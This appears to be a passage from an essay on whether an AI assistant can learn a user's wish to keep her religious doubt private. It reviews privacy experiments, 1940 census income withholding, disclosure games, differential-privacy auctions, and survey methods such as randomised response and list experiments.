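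Lin had 2,583 participants left after removing duplicates and people who rushed. Her main estimates come from those who had to tick a box to share. When sharing had no consequences and earned nothing, 50% shared their gender and 29% shared information about their children. With payment averaging 33 cents an answer, the figures rose to 70% and 53%. Lin estimates that the average person would want $0.14 to give up privacy about gender and $2.37 to give it up about children. To get 97.5% of people to share, a firm would have to pay $2.19 for gender and $5.08 for purchase plans.

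When purchase plans affected the prize, people who intended to buy also became more willing to reveal their plans, and people who did not intend to buy became less willing. The change for income was not statistically significant. Lin thinks the two preferences may have worked against each other there, because richer participants gained more by sharing but also had a stronger intrinsic preference for privacy. But elsewhere her manuscript describes people with strong intrinsic preferences as less wealthy.

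The experiment supports the reworded premise 2. People sometimes withhold information even when sharing it seems to have no consequences, and they also respond to consequences, so a refusal alone could come from either motive. Lin warns firms not to infer that anyone who hides something must have something to hide. But the stakes were small, and participants who had answered "prefer not to say" in the first stage had nothing to share in the second, so the experiment could not measure how they valued their most private facts. It also assumes that nobody in the first group feared a consequence Lin had not mentioned. She argues that they had no reason to, since they had never heard of the company.

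Mara's assistant could not copy the method. Lin could decide who would face consequences, but the assistant cannot stop a town from forming opinions. Lin also collected the private facts before people had any reason to guard them from the company, and if an assistant did that to its user, she would be right to stop trusting it. Even with a perfect experiment, the results would describe a population. The middle 95% of Lin's estimates for gender run from −$1.04 to $2.19, so some people would pay to share their gender and others would charge for it. The average of $0.14 is therefore a very poor guide to any one person's preference.

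### Income and the 1940 census

The 1940 United States census, the first to ask people how much they earned in wages, provides a much larger case. Refusing to answer was a crime, punishable by a fine or up to 60 days in prison, but the Census Bureau did not enforce the penalty. In *Demand for Privacy from the U.S. Government*, Cullen and Nicholas (2026) studied 24.9 million wage earners aged 25 to 65 and found that 5.1% of them, or about 1.2 million people, gave no figure. They tried to infer the motive from who these people were.

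| Possible motive | Who should withhold most | What Cullen and Nicholas found |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that other people will find out | Those whose income differs most from their neighbours' | Rates nearly twice as high in the top and bottom tenths of predicted income as in the rest |
| Privacy as a right in itself | People in Republican counties, since Republicans led the opposition to the question | Almost no relation to the Republican vote |
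| Fear of misuse by the government | Groups at risk of persecution | Less withholding where the risk was greater |

Cullen and Nicholas tested the first motive in several other ways. Withholding was about 38% more common in the most unequal tenth of counties than in the most equal tenth. A 10% wider gap in housing wealth between a household and the census taker who visited it went with a 2.5% increase in the rate of withholding, and it did not seem to matter which was richer. When they substituted a random census taker from another state, they found no comparable effect.

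Their best evidence comes from an earlier leak. In 1924 and 1925, newspapers in some counties printed the names and tax payments of high earners. In the counties where these papers circulated most widely, people old enough to remember the lists withheld their income about a quarter more often in 1940 than otherwise expected. Younger people in the same places showed little difference. Here the expected penalty varied for reasons largely unrelated to anyone's taste for privacy, and Mara's calendar lacks that kind of variation.

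Cullen and Nicholas conclude that social exposure was the main motive and that there is little evidence of intrinsic ones. The first claim is well supported. The second depends on treating a county's Republican vote as a measure of how much its residents valued privacy for itself. They also tried religiosity and government spending, but these measure it no more directly. If a taste for privacy were equally common in every county, it would produce refusals without producing any differences between counties. The refusal rate averaged about five percent and differed by only about two percentage points between the most and least unequal counties, so most of the refusals would have occurred without that difference. Lin's participants show that a taste for privacy exists, at least for some people and some facts.

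Inferring one person's motive from such a pattern is even harder. Suppose, using invented figures, that 4% of people withhold in an equal county and 6% in an unequal one, and that every motive except fear of exposure is equally common in both. Then at least two of every six people who withhold in the unequal county do so out of fear of exposure. The other four may have a different motive, or may be people who would fear exposure anywhere. The chance that a particular person who withheld there did so out of fear of exposure is therefore between a third and 1, and a larger census would not narrow that range.

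One also has to assume that the person whose income is missing was the one who withheld it. But the census taker usually spoke to one member of the household, who answered for the rest. Joseph McCarthy, the future anti-communist senator, worked all 52 weeks of 1939 as a judge in Wisconsin, yet his recorded wage is zero. His sister-in-law had answered the questions. She may have been protecting his privacy, at his request or on her own initiative, or she may not have known what he earned. When Cullen and Nicholas looked only at people who had answered for themselves, a one-standard-deviation increase in inequality raised withholding by 5.8%, compared with 21% in the full sample.

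Even someone who refused to state his income in person might not have wanted to hide it from everyone. The Census Bureau let people write the figure on a confidential form and seal it in an envelope addressed to Washington, and about 200,000 did so. They were apparently willing to tell the government what they earned but not the neighbour at the door. Cullen and Nicholas count the sealed forms they found as withholding, which is reasonable for their purposes. An assistant that drew the same conclusion about Mara would miss the possibility that she hides her doubt only from the town and would gladly discuss it with someone else.

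### Openness is weaker evidence

People who disclose something may still want it hidden. In the census, Japanese residents whose characteristics put them at greater risk of internment during the coming war were less likely to withhold their income, and so were Mexican residents in places with more police. Cullen and Nicholas suggest that vulnerable people felt pressure to comply. If they are right, some of those who most wanted to refuse may have answered most readily, because refusing could draw attention to them.

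A more common reason is that people do not know what they are revealing. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) surveyed 240 people in the United States about what a language model could infer from short texts. Each participant read four comments from an artificial dataset, each containing clues to one fact about its supposed author, such as age, income or place of birth. They then rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight such facts. Participants spotted 48% of the facts that a model could infer. Someone answering at random would have spotted 40%, because two of the five possible ratings counted as a yes. Only 8% of participants got all four right, and 14% missed all four. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%, which is well below chance.

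Wang and colleagues then told the participants which fact the model could infer and asked them to rewrite the comment to prevent it. About 28% of the rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's under the same instructions and at most 24% of those from a tool designed to remove explicit personal details. Participants often changed the wording but left the clue. In one comment, a man mentioned that people respected him more for driving them around, and the model inferred that he drove a taxi. A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still inferred his job. Making a comment vaguer or more general worked better than paraphrasing it.

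These people were not describing themselves and might have taken more care with their own secrets. But they knew the survey was about privacy and were looking for clues, which few people do when they write an ordinary message. Once they knew what the model could infer, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four facts, and 28% were not concerned about any.

The revealed-preference reply therefore has even less force when someone is open. Its step (a) requires a deliberate choice, and a person who doesn't notice that her message gives something away hasn't chosen to reveal it. As a rough estimate, suppose that half the people whose messages give away their occupation would mind if a model inferred it. If those who mind notice the clue 21% of the time and remove it in 28% of those cases, about 6% of them succeed. The other 94% send the clue, as does everyone who doesn't mind. An observer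 who sees a clue should therefore lower his estimate that the writer would mind from 50% to about 48%. The two rates come from separate tasks, and people who notice a clue may be better than average at removing it, so the true change could be larger. Still, if Mara writes to a friend that she has started to look forward to rainy Sundays, when half the choir stays at home, the assistant learns almost nothing about whether she minds it knowing of her doubt, even though it has learned something about the doubt itself.

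## Why would people misreport their wish to conceal?

If Mara's assistant asks whether it should keep anything about her religious life from other people, a yes would suggest that she has a secret, because people with nothing to hide have little reason to say yes. Mara knows this, so she has a motive to say no even if she wants secrecy. This is the reason for premise 3, that people also censor what they say about their wish to conceal.

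Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in Mara's town are doubters, and everyone answers the assistant's question honestly. 160 doubters answer yes, as do 80 believers who have some innocent reason, such as a quarrel with the minister. Two thirds of the people who say yes are then doubters, compared with a fifth of the town. Anyone who saw Mara's yes, perhaps a relative who shares her computer, would have good grounds to suspect her. Only about 5% of those who say no are doubters, so she is much safer saying no. If 120 of the 160 doubters reason this way and falsely deny their wish to conceal, the share of doubters among those who say no rises to about 18%, and the assistant can learn very little from a no.

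How much a request for secrecy suggests doubt depends on how much more often doubters ask for it than believers do. If both groups asked equally often, a request would reveal nothing. People do keep happy secrets, and *This article explains the secrecy paradox, but don't tell anyone!* gives the examples of a long-awaited pregnancy, a coming promotion and a planned marriage proposal. A general request for privacy may therefore be fairly safe, but a request for privacy about religion in a devout town is not.

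### When silence counts as bad news

Economists first worked out this kind of inference for sellers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may state the number, say "at least six", or say nothing, but he cannot lie. A seller with a full box will label it, because buyers will pay more. Once the full boxes have labels, the best unlabelled box holds 99 apples, so its seller gains by labelling it too. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, down to the empty box. Buyers therefore conclude that an unlabelled box is empty and that "at least six" means exactly six, and sellers disclose everything.

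In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who can withhold data about his product but cannot misreport them. The buyer adopts a strategy of "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavourable.

The argument depends on several conditions. In Grossman's version, the seller's statements are true, buyers can check them at no cost after the sale, and buyers know that the seller knows what he is selling. In Milgrom's, communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains that the argument fails when the audience is unsure how much the speaker knows. For example, someone in Mara's town who declines to discuss her faith may not have worked out what she believes.

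More importantly, people in the town cannot prove that they believe. A seller who wants to hide a half-empty box of apples can only stay silent, and buyers infer the truth from his silence. Mara can also lie. If her neighbours would read silence as doubt, she has a reason to say that she believes, and if they would read a wish for secrecy as doubt, she has a reason to deny that wish. The inference that forces honest sellers to disclose therefore gives her a motive to misreport.

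*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested how strongly people infer bad news from silence, in a laboratory game with 324 participants. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, receivers should take silence to mean 1, and every sender with a higher number should reveal it. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 did so, but most of those with a 2 stayed silent. Their silence was profitable because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing.

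In sessions of 45 rounds, play reached the theoretical outcome only when participants switched roles and learned the number after every round. Switching roles without that feedback had little effect. People rarely find out whether they guessed right about a neighbour's silence, so Mara's neighbours may infer less from her silence than the theory predicts.

That reduces the danger she faces, but her answer depends on what she expects her neighbours to think. The experiment supports premise 3. Senders' decisions about what to reveal closely followed their beliefs about what receivers would guess, and those beliefs were correct on average. Someone who decides how to answer a question about secrecy in the same way will not always answer it truthfully.

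### The cost of declining to answer

People can think less of someone for refusing to answer even when they don't suspect the worst. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on how people judge those who withhold. In the first, 126 participants chose between two potential dates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *On job applications and dating websites, it's better to reveal* (2016). Both dates had filled in a questionnaire about five unsavoury behaviours, such as failing to tell a partner about a sexually transmitted disease. The "revealer" answered every question, while the "hider" gave the same answers to three questions and ticked "choose not to answer" for the other two. Overall, 79% preferred the revealer (Business Insider, *There's a simple but counterintuitive way to get everyone from potential employers*). Even when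 the revealer admitted to doing all five frequently, 64% chose that person, although the hider could not have been worse.

Two follow-up experiments tested whether people dislike missing answers or deliberate withholding by adding a third candidate, whose answers had supposedly been lost to a computer fault. Participants liked this candidate less than the revealer but more than the hider, so people object to both the missing answers and the choice to withhold them. Discover Magazine's *We Don't Trust People Who Withhold Personal Information* describes a version about good deeds such as giving blood, in which the hider still did badly.

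The next two experiments were about trust. In one, a player received $5 and could send any part of it to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Players sent less to partners who had declined to answer personal questions. In the other, participants acted as employers and chose between an applicant whose lowest exam grade was an F and an applicant who would not reveal their lowest grade. Although the second applicant could not have done worse, 89% hired the first.

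That last result differs from the reasoning about apples. John explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Research gives edge to fessing up* that participants guessed the hider's lowest grade to be higher than the revealer's, yet trusted the hider less. They were judging the applicant's character, and she concludes that suspicions about the missing answer do not explain the effect. She limits the finding to situations where people expect an answer, such as after a direct question. Mara's neighbours may never notice that she does not bring up her beliefs, but if the assistant asks about them directly, declining to answer becomes conspicuous.

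Other research suggests that audiences can be more forgiving. *Mind The (Information) Gap* reports six experiments in which consumers failed to distinguish marketers' deliberate omissions from accidental ones, and made generous guesses about what was missing even when they knew the omission was deliberate. People may care less about a product's missing details than about a partner's refusal to answer.

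A finding by John and colleagues is some evidence against premise 3. They asked participants to imagine that they occasionally smoked marijuana and were applying for a job that asked about drugs. Seventy percent would have declined to answer, although participants acting as employers preferred applicants who admitted drug use. If people do not foresee how bad a refusal looks, they have less reason to hide that they are concealing something.

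But those applicants preferred to refuse rather than confess, whereas Mara can also deny that she has anything to keep secret. And not everyone is so unaware of how concealment looks. *Information-Optional Policies and the Gender Concealment Gap* (Exley, Fisman and colleagues, 2024) found that when universities let students conceal grades, women concealed less than men did, and men's grade averages gained nearly 50% more from the policy. Its surveys and experiments suggest that women may conceal less because they expect observers to think worse of the grades they conceal. If so, at least some people avoid concealing because of what it might suggest.

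*Unequal treatment toward copartisans versus non-copartisans is reduced* (2021), by Abascal, Makovi and Sargsyan, reports an experiment that can be used to compare withholding one's political party with lying about it. American Democrats and Republicans each divided $2 with a partner, who always learned the participant's party. Depending on the version of the game, the partner then had to state their own party honestly, could withhold it, or could change their answer. The analysis covers 2,538 participants, and the table shows how many gave their partner at least half the money.

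| What the partner did | Participants who gave at least half |
|---|---|
| Named the other party, with no chance to hide or lie | 37.34% |
| Withheld their party | 34.94% |
| Claimed the participant's party, with a chance to lie | 41.78% |
| – and the participant believed it | 49.45% |
| – and the participant did not believe it | 23.92% |

When a partner withheld their party, 86.42% of participants concluded that the partner belonged to the other party, and participants treated these partners about the same as open opponents (the small difference was not statistically significant). Partners who claimed to share the participant's party did best if they were believed and worst if they were not. Abascal and colleagues call lying risky for this reason, and when partners could lie, open opponents did nearly as well on average (40.80%) as those who claimed the same party. Still, partners who claimed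 the same party did better on average than those who withheld. These two averages come from different versions of the game, played by strangers for small sums, so the gap is only suggestive. Mara would also have far more than a dollar to lose by being open, and she is practised at being believed.

Participants also inferred motives. One strong Democrat assumed that a silent partner was a Republican who expected punishment, and kept the money because of the partner's apparent mistrust. If Mara told her neighbours that she kept something back because she feared them, they might resent the accusation as much as the doubt.

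### A price that gives the secret away

People may misreport how much they want to keep a fact private because that wish can itself reveal the fact. This difficulty remains even when nobody can lie about the fact itself, a case Ghosh and Roth (2011) studied in *Selling Privacy at Auction*. In their example, Alice visits an oncologist and afterwards puts a much higher value on her privacy. Anyone who notices the change can guess that she may have cancer.

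Some evidence links illness to secrecy. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* reports surveys in which sicker respondents were slightly but significantly more likely to have withheld something from their clinician. The most common reasons patients gave included fear of judgement and embarrassment. Withholding information from a doctor differs from valuing privacy from the public, though, and a slight correlation would reveal only a little about Alice. Ghosh and Roth's result does not depend on a particular correlation, because they ask what an analyst can promise without knowing how strong it is.

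In one model, an analyst wants to know how many of n people have some embarrassing condition. Each person i has a private bit, 1 if she has the condition and 0 if not. The analyst must pay each person for the privacy she loses. A hospital already holds the bits, or the analyst can check them with a blood test, so a person can misstate only how much she minds the use of her data.

To put a number on that loss, Ghosh and Roth use *differential privacy*, a standard that limits how much one person's data can affect what an observer sees. If D and D′ are two databases that differ only in the data of person i, a procedure A must satisfy

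Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(εᵢ) · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

for every set of outcomes S. When εᵢ is 0, her data have no effect. When it is small, any outcome is almost as likely whatever her data, so the outcome reveals little about her. In the simplest version of the model, her cost is vᵢεᵢ, where vᵢ measures how much she values her privacy.

Suppose first that the analyst has to pay people only for the use of their bits. Ghosh and Roth design auctions for this case in which everyone does best by stating her true vᵢ. The analyst buys data from those who ask least and adds random noise to the total. But Alice's high bid would expose her, and the analyst would not pay her for that exposure.

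They therefore extend the protection to the valuations, so that neither the estimate nor the total payment may depend much on anyone's vᵢ. An estimate is *k-accurate* if it misses the true count by k or more at most a third of the time. Under the extended protection, if valuations can be arbitrarily large, their Theorem 5.1 rules out k-accuracy for every k below n/2 in any procedure that asks people for their valuations and pays everyone at least her cost. Accuracy just below n/2 is a very low bar, because an analyst who always answered n/2 without looking at any data would never be off by more than n/2.

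The proof is short.

1. Run the procedure on any database. The estimate has at least an even chance of landing in one half of the range from 0 to n. Say it is the lower half, so that the upper half has a probability of at most 1/2.
2. Now change everyone's bit to 1. The true count is n, so an accurate procedure must give an estimate in the upper half with a probability of at least 2/3.
3. Changing one person's bit can multiply a probability by at most e^(εᵢ), and changing everyone's can multiply it by at most e^(Σεᵢ). Hence 2/3 ≤ e^(Σεᵢ) · 1/2, and the total privacy loss Σεᵢ is at least ln(4/3), about 0.29.
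4. Each person must receive at least vᵢεᵢ. The total payment is therefore at least ln(4/3) times the lowest valuation in the group.
5. The payment is also subject to differential privacy. If a payment has no chance of occurring under one set of valuations, it has no chance under any other, since multiplying zero by e^(Σεᵢ) still gives zero. For any finite payment, one can imagine valuations so high that it would be too small, so it can never occur at all.

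(If the estimate favours the upper half in step 1, the same argument works with everyone's bit changed to 0.)

For example, if nobody values her privacy below $1,000 per unit of ε, the analyst must pay at least $288 in total. If nobody values it below $1 million, he must pay at least about $288,000. By Step 5, he cannot pay just $288 even to the first group, because that would reveal that their valuations were not in the millions. He cannot pay just $288,000 either, because that would reveal that their valuations were not in the billions, and so on without end.

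An obvious remedy, which Ghosh and Roth discuss in Remark 5.2, is to set a limit on valuations. People who value their privacy above the limit would not take part, and they may differ from the rest in the fact the analyst wants to measure. In Mara's town, 200 of the 1,000 people are doubters. If a limit keeps away 100 doubters and 50 believers, the analyst finds 100 doubters among 850 participants, or about 12%, when the true share is 20%. He knows that 150 people stayed away but not how many of them doubt. Ghosh and Roth introduced the auction to avoid this kind of bias, and they call the remedy unsatisfying.

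Their model matters for the regress because the private bit is already verified. An honest record of every inclination would not make it safe for people to state their wishes about those inclinations, so the difficulty arises at the second level alone. This supports Premise 3 independently of people's reasons for hiding their inclinations.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not prove the regress. It concerns an analyst who must pay people for lost privacy under a strict mathematical standard, while Mara's assistant pays her nothing and is trying to understand one person whose data it already has. The theorem also does not predict that people will lie. It shows that an analyst cannot keep a certain combination of promises, but one who gave up a promise, for example by underpaying some people, could still obtain an estimate. The model has no third level, because a single number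 vᵢ sets the price of both a leak about Alice's illness and a leak about vᵢ itself. It therefore needs no separate measure of how much she minds revealing how much she minds. Like a refusal to share data, vᵢ does not distinguish concealment a person endorses from concealment they were pressured into.

Fleischer and Lyu (2012), in *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*, found a way around the theorem by changing what the analyst asks and what he knows. Their example is a database of damaged cars. Owners of damaged cars have more to lose from disclosure, so stating a high cost suggests damage. Their analyst offers everyone the same contract instead of asking for costs. The contract lists a payment for each possible answer in the database, and people accept or refuse it. The analyst checks the data of only those who accept, and pays them the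 listed amount.

Under their standard, the analyst must pay whenever he learns anything about a person's data. People who refuse get nothing, so their refusal must not reveal anything. Suppose a contract in Mara's town offered $50 to doubters and $5 to believers, on the assumption that 80% of each group would accept. Refusing would then reveal nothing about a person's beliefs. If 160 doubters accepted, the analyst could divide by 0.8 and infer that there were 200 doubters in total.

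But the analyst has to know how much people in each group value their privacy. Fleischer and Lyu assume that these distributions are accurate and public, though each person's cost stays private and has no upper limit. Suppose only 60% of the 200 doubters would accept the contract. Then 120 doubters and 640 believers accept, and an analyst who expects 80% acceptance divides 120 by 0.8 and estimates 150 doubters. He may notice that 760 people accepted when he expected about 800, but he would see the same figures if there were 150 doubters and 80% of them accepted, along with about 75% of the believers. Refusing would also become evidence of doubt, since a third of those who refused would be doubters, compared with a fifth of the whole group.

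The distributions serve as a second concealment model because they link what people want to hide to how strongly they want to hide it. Fleischer and Lyu take such a model as given and show what an analyst can do with it, but Mara's assistant still has to find one.

They also show that asking people for their costs still fails when the distributions are known and the conditions on honesty and participation are weaker. If the analyst promises to cover every cost, he must pay more to people who state very high costs, so people with modest costs gain by exaggerating. These people overstate their wish for secrecy because doing so earns them more money, whereas Mara understates hers because a strong wish looks suspicious. An assistant therefore cannot correct people's answers without evidence of which way they misreport.

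### Professing contentment with silence

Where silence is the norm, people may also claim to like it. If Mara had already told the assistant about her doubt in confidence, discussing her secrecy would reveal nothing more about her beliefs, but she could still have reasons not to say that she resents it. Complaining would accuse her neighbours of intolerance, mark her as someone who might speak out, and lead people to ask why she has put up with the silence for so long. She can avoid all this by saying, "I'm happy to keep it to myself." If most doubters say the same, each may wrongly conclude that the others are content, and this pluralistic ignorance makes it even harder to complain.

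In an invented survey, 200 people in Mara's region have admitted their doubt to an interviewer, who then asks whether they are content to stay silent about it in public. Of these, 150 say yes and 50 say no. If everyone who is content says so, and a share r of the discontented doubters admit their discontent, then there are 50/r discontented doubters, by the same division that gave the number of hidden disbelievers at the first level. Since there are only 200 people, r must be between 0.25 and 1.

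| Share of the discontented who admit it (r) | Discontented | Content | Share who want concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.33 | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 200 | 0 | 0% |

The survey is consistent with a region where three quarters of the admitted doubters want to stay silent and with one where none of them do. A larger survey would not reveal r, just as it would not reveal q at the first level.

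Even the 75% ceiling depends on the assumption that doubters who are content to conceal their doubts never misreport. Some who like their privacy might tell an interviewer who plainly admires openness that they long to speak freely. If misreporting can run in both directions, all 200 could be content even though 50 said otherwise, and the answers alone would be consistent with any share from 0 to 100%.

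The value of r can decide what the assistant does. In the weekend course example, booking is worth +4 to Mara if she attends services out of fear and −6 if she attends for the company. Suppose the assistant knows that she doubts and uses the 200 as a guide to her motives. Taking their answers at face value gives a 75% chance that she is content, so booking is worth −3.5 on average. If only a third of the discontented admit it (r = 1/3), the chance that she is content falls to 25%, and booking is worth +1.5. Booking becomes worthwhile once r falls below about 0.42, but the survey can't show whether r is above or below that figure.

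People who have confessed their doubt to an interviewer may still misreport their wish to conceal it, because a person may trust an interviewer with her own secret and still not want to criticise her family and friends. It is plausible that some of them are candid about both, and premise 3 does not require everyone to misreport, but their candour about the doubt does not establish that r is close to 1. It also helps least with the people for whom the assistant most needs an answer, those who have told nobody about their doubt. They are not among the 200, and if fear keeps them from admitting the doubt, it may well keep them from admitting the fear. Anonymous questions might reach more of them, if they believe the promise of anonymity.

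## Do anonymous questions and survey techniques solve the problem?

Anonymity helps only if people believe they have it. Survey researchers have therefore developed ways of asking questions that hide a person's answer even from the interviewer. If one of these methods showed how often people misreport, the assistant could replace its guess about concealment with a measurement. Premise 4, that no other evidence removes the need for an uncheckable assumption, would then be false.

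### Hiding the answer from the interviewer

Stanley Warner published the first such method, *randomised response*, in 1965. In a common version, each of the 1,000 people in Mara's town would toss a coin where nobody else can see it. Anyone who gets heads says yes. Anyone who gets tails says truthfully whether she disbelieves. If d is the share of disbelievers, the share who say yes is

y = 1/2 + d/2, so d = 2y − 1.

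With 200 disbelievers, about 500 people say yes because of the coin, and another 100 because they got tails and disbelieve. The researcher counts 600 and works out that d is 0.2, but cannot tell which people said yes for which reason.

When researchers asked the town directly, they did not know q, the share of disbelievers who admit it. Here a coin with known odds links belief to answer, so researchers know that part of the concealment model from the design. They still have to assume that people follow the instructions, and people may not if they misunderstand them or distrust the protection. People would have some reason for distrust, because one in three of those who say yes disbelieves, compared with one in five in the town. A devout person who gets heads may therefore not want to say yes. If 50 of the people with heads say no instead, the number of yes answers falls to 550 and the estimate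 to 10%, half the true figure.

In a *list experiment*, researchers read a random half of the participants a list of harmless statements, and read the other half the same list with a sensitive statement added. Participants say only how many of the statements apply to them. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.7, the sensitive statement applies to about 20% of people. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) mentions an attempt to count American atheists this way.

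Random assignment makes the two halves alike, so researchers need no theory of who would have lied to a direct question. They must still assume that people count the sensitive item honestly ("no liars") and that its presence does not change how they count the others ("no design effects"). The method also fails to protect someone if every item applies to her, because her total reveals her answer to the sensitive one. As Blair and colleagues point out, a list cannot hide an answer from the person giving it. It would therefore not help if Mara did not want to admit her doubt to herself.

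### Paying for the truth

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, which leaves answers visible but pays people in a way that rewards honesty. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, define the score of an answer as

log(share who gave the answer / average share that people predicted),

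where the average is a geometric mean. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted therefore score well. Suppose 20% of the town admit disbelief, and predictions average 10%. Each admission scores log 2, or 0.69, and each profession of belief scores log(0.8/0.9), or −0.12.

Respondents do best by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. A disbeliever thinks disbelief is more common than believers think it is. She therefore expects the average prediction of disbelief, which includes believers' guesses, to be too low, and her true answer to be more common than predicted. A believer reasons the same way about belief.

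The researcher no longer needs to know why someone might lie, as long as telling the truth scores higher. But Prelec's proof assumes that people start from a common prior, update it by Bayes' rule based on their own opinion, and expect others to be truthful. The last assumption is doubtful in Mara's town. If most doubters lie, and only 2% admit disbelief when the average prediction is 5%, each admission scores log 0.4, or −0.92, and a doubter does better by lying. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that honesty is only one of the game's equilibria, and that real respondents are unlikely to satisfy all the assumptions.

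Their experiments tested whether the method works anyway. In the first, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. The researchers had invented 24 of these, so any claim to recognise one of the 24 was false. One group heard that a scoring system rewarded honesty and that the top third would win $25 each. In the control group, a random third won the same prize. People told that honesty was rewarded claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the control group and about as many real ones, even when they could earn an extra ten cents for every item they said they recognised. In another experiment, people who received the payments without any explanation made fewer false claims as the survey went on.

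This is good evidence that the method reduces boasting and carelessness. Mara, however, is tempted to hide something, and a chance to win $25 is small compared with the friends and customers she could lose. Researchers also have to see her answer to score it, so she gives up the protection a coin flip would offer.

### A vote with a known result

To validate these methods, researchers need a sensitive question whose true answer they can find out. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, used a 2011 referendum in Mississippi on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A telephone poll the day before found that 44% of likely voters planned to vote against it, but 57.6% of voters voted against it.

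Rosenfeld and colleagues surveyed 2,655 people who had voted in that election according to public records. They chose 19 counties where the amendment did worse than the Republican vote for governor predicted, because voters there might be especially likely to hide their opposition. In the official count, 65.3% of votes in those counties were against the amendment. When interviewers asked directly, 30.5% of respondents said they had voted no and 45.4% said yes. Among those who named a side, only 40% said no.

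In the randomised response version, people said yes if their coin came up heads or they had voted for the amendment. Of those who answered, 68.5% said yes, which implies 37% support and 63% opposition, close to the official count. In the list experiment, the control group heard four items, such as discussing politics with family and paying union dues, and reported having done 1.544 of them on average. A second group, whose list also included voting for the amendment, averaged 2.106. The difference implies 56.2% support and only 43.8% opposition. Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried an *endorsement experiment*, in which people rated the governor, and half of them first heard that he had campaigned for the amendment. A lower rating in that half is taken as a sign of opposition.

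The table shows how far each method's weighted estimates were from the official count, on average across the counties.

| Method | People asked | Did not know or refused | Average error in the "no" vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2,655 | 19.4% | −23.6 points |
| List experiment | 1,352 | About 2% | −14.9 points |
| Endorsement experiment | 1,841 | Under 1% | +6.9 points |
| Randomised response | 943 | 13.3% | +4.0 points |

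This counts against any sweeping version of premise 4. The researchers assumed a link between votes and answers, and the official count could have shown that they were wrong.

The success of randomised response is a little puzzling, though. Under the instructions, only someone who got tails and had not voted for the amendment would say no. The coin therefore did not protect the people who had something to hide, and the method worked only if they did not notice this or did not mind.

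Some people also didn't follow the instructions. In a practice round, they had to say yes if their coin came up heads or they had voted in the election. Everyone in the sample had voted, so everyone should have said yes, but about 8% said no. Interviewers later asked how that toss had come out, and 65% of those who answered said heads.

Some people may have said "heads" without tossing a coin, and the estimate depends on how they answered the sensitive question. Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate that opposition would be 54.9% if these people were as likely as everyone else to say yes to it. If instead 65% of people said yes whatever their vote, the 31.5% who said no would all come from the remaining 35%, and opposition would be 90%. Neither figure matches the official count, but the survey answers alone could not have ruled out either one.

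### Errors that cancel

Because ballots are secret, Rosenfeld and colleagues could check totals but not individual answers. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) warn in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* that a total can be accurate because false admissions happen to balance false denials. They tested the *crosswise model*, a form of randomised response in which a person says only whether her answers to two questions are the same. One question might be whether she disbelieves, and the other whether her mother's birthday is in January or February. Researchers know how common such birthdays are, so they can work out the share of disbelievers.

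The participants were 1,685 members of a German online panel. A third answered direct questions and the rest used the crosswise model. Two of the questions were about receiving a donor organ and having Chagas disease, which almost nobody in the panel would have experienced. Under direct questioning, nobody reported a donor organ and only 2 of 547 people reported the disease. The crosswise estimates were 8% for the donor organ and 5% for the disease.

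The crosswise estimate for excessive drinking was also 12 points higher than the direct one. Researchers had usually taken such a gap as a sign of more honest answers, assuming that nobody falsely admits to something undesirable. The organ and disease questions show that this assumption fails here.

Careless answers could produce errors of this size. If 10% of respondents answered at random, the crosswise model would estimate that about 5% of all respondents had a disease that nobody has. According to Schnapp's *Sensitive Question Techniques and Careless Responding*, random answers are frequent and pull crosswise estimates towards 50%. Höglinger and Diekmann tested several explanations, but each accounted for only some of the errors.

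They also asked whether people held the German university entrance qualification, and compared the answers with what the same people had said earlier. The false positive rate was 7%, yet the estimated total was not significantly wrong, because false positives and false negatives almost cancelled out. A method can therefore estimate a group's total accurately even when it misclassifies many of the group's members. Errors may have cancelled out in the same way in Mississippi. Wolter and Diekmann's *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* extended the search for false positives to list experiments.

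### How much do people misreport?

The regress would matter less if people rarely misreported. Blair and colleagues compared list experiments with direct questions in 264 cases and found the gap was typically below 10 percentage points. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* gives a corrected average gap of 3.5 points where researchers had expected people to underreport something. The average was about 12 points where they had expected overreporting. People showed little sign of hiding racial or religious prejudice, but they overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by about 14 points.

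Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport a sensitive matter only when four conditions hold: they have an audience in mind, think it could learn or guess their answer, believe it prefers a particular answer, and expect bad consequences if they don't give that answer. An assistant could use this as a rough guide and take people at their word on most subjects. But Mara's doubt meets all four conditions, so her position is closer to that of a citizen under an authoritarian regime.

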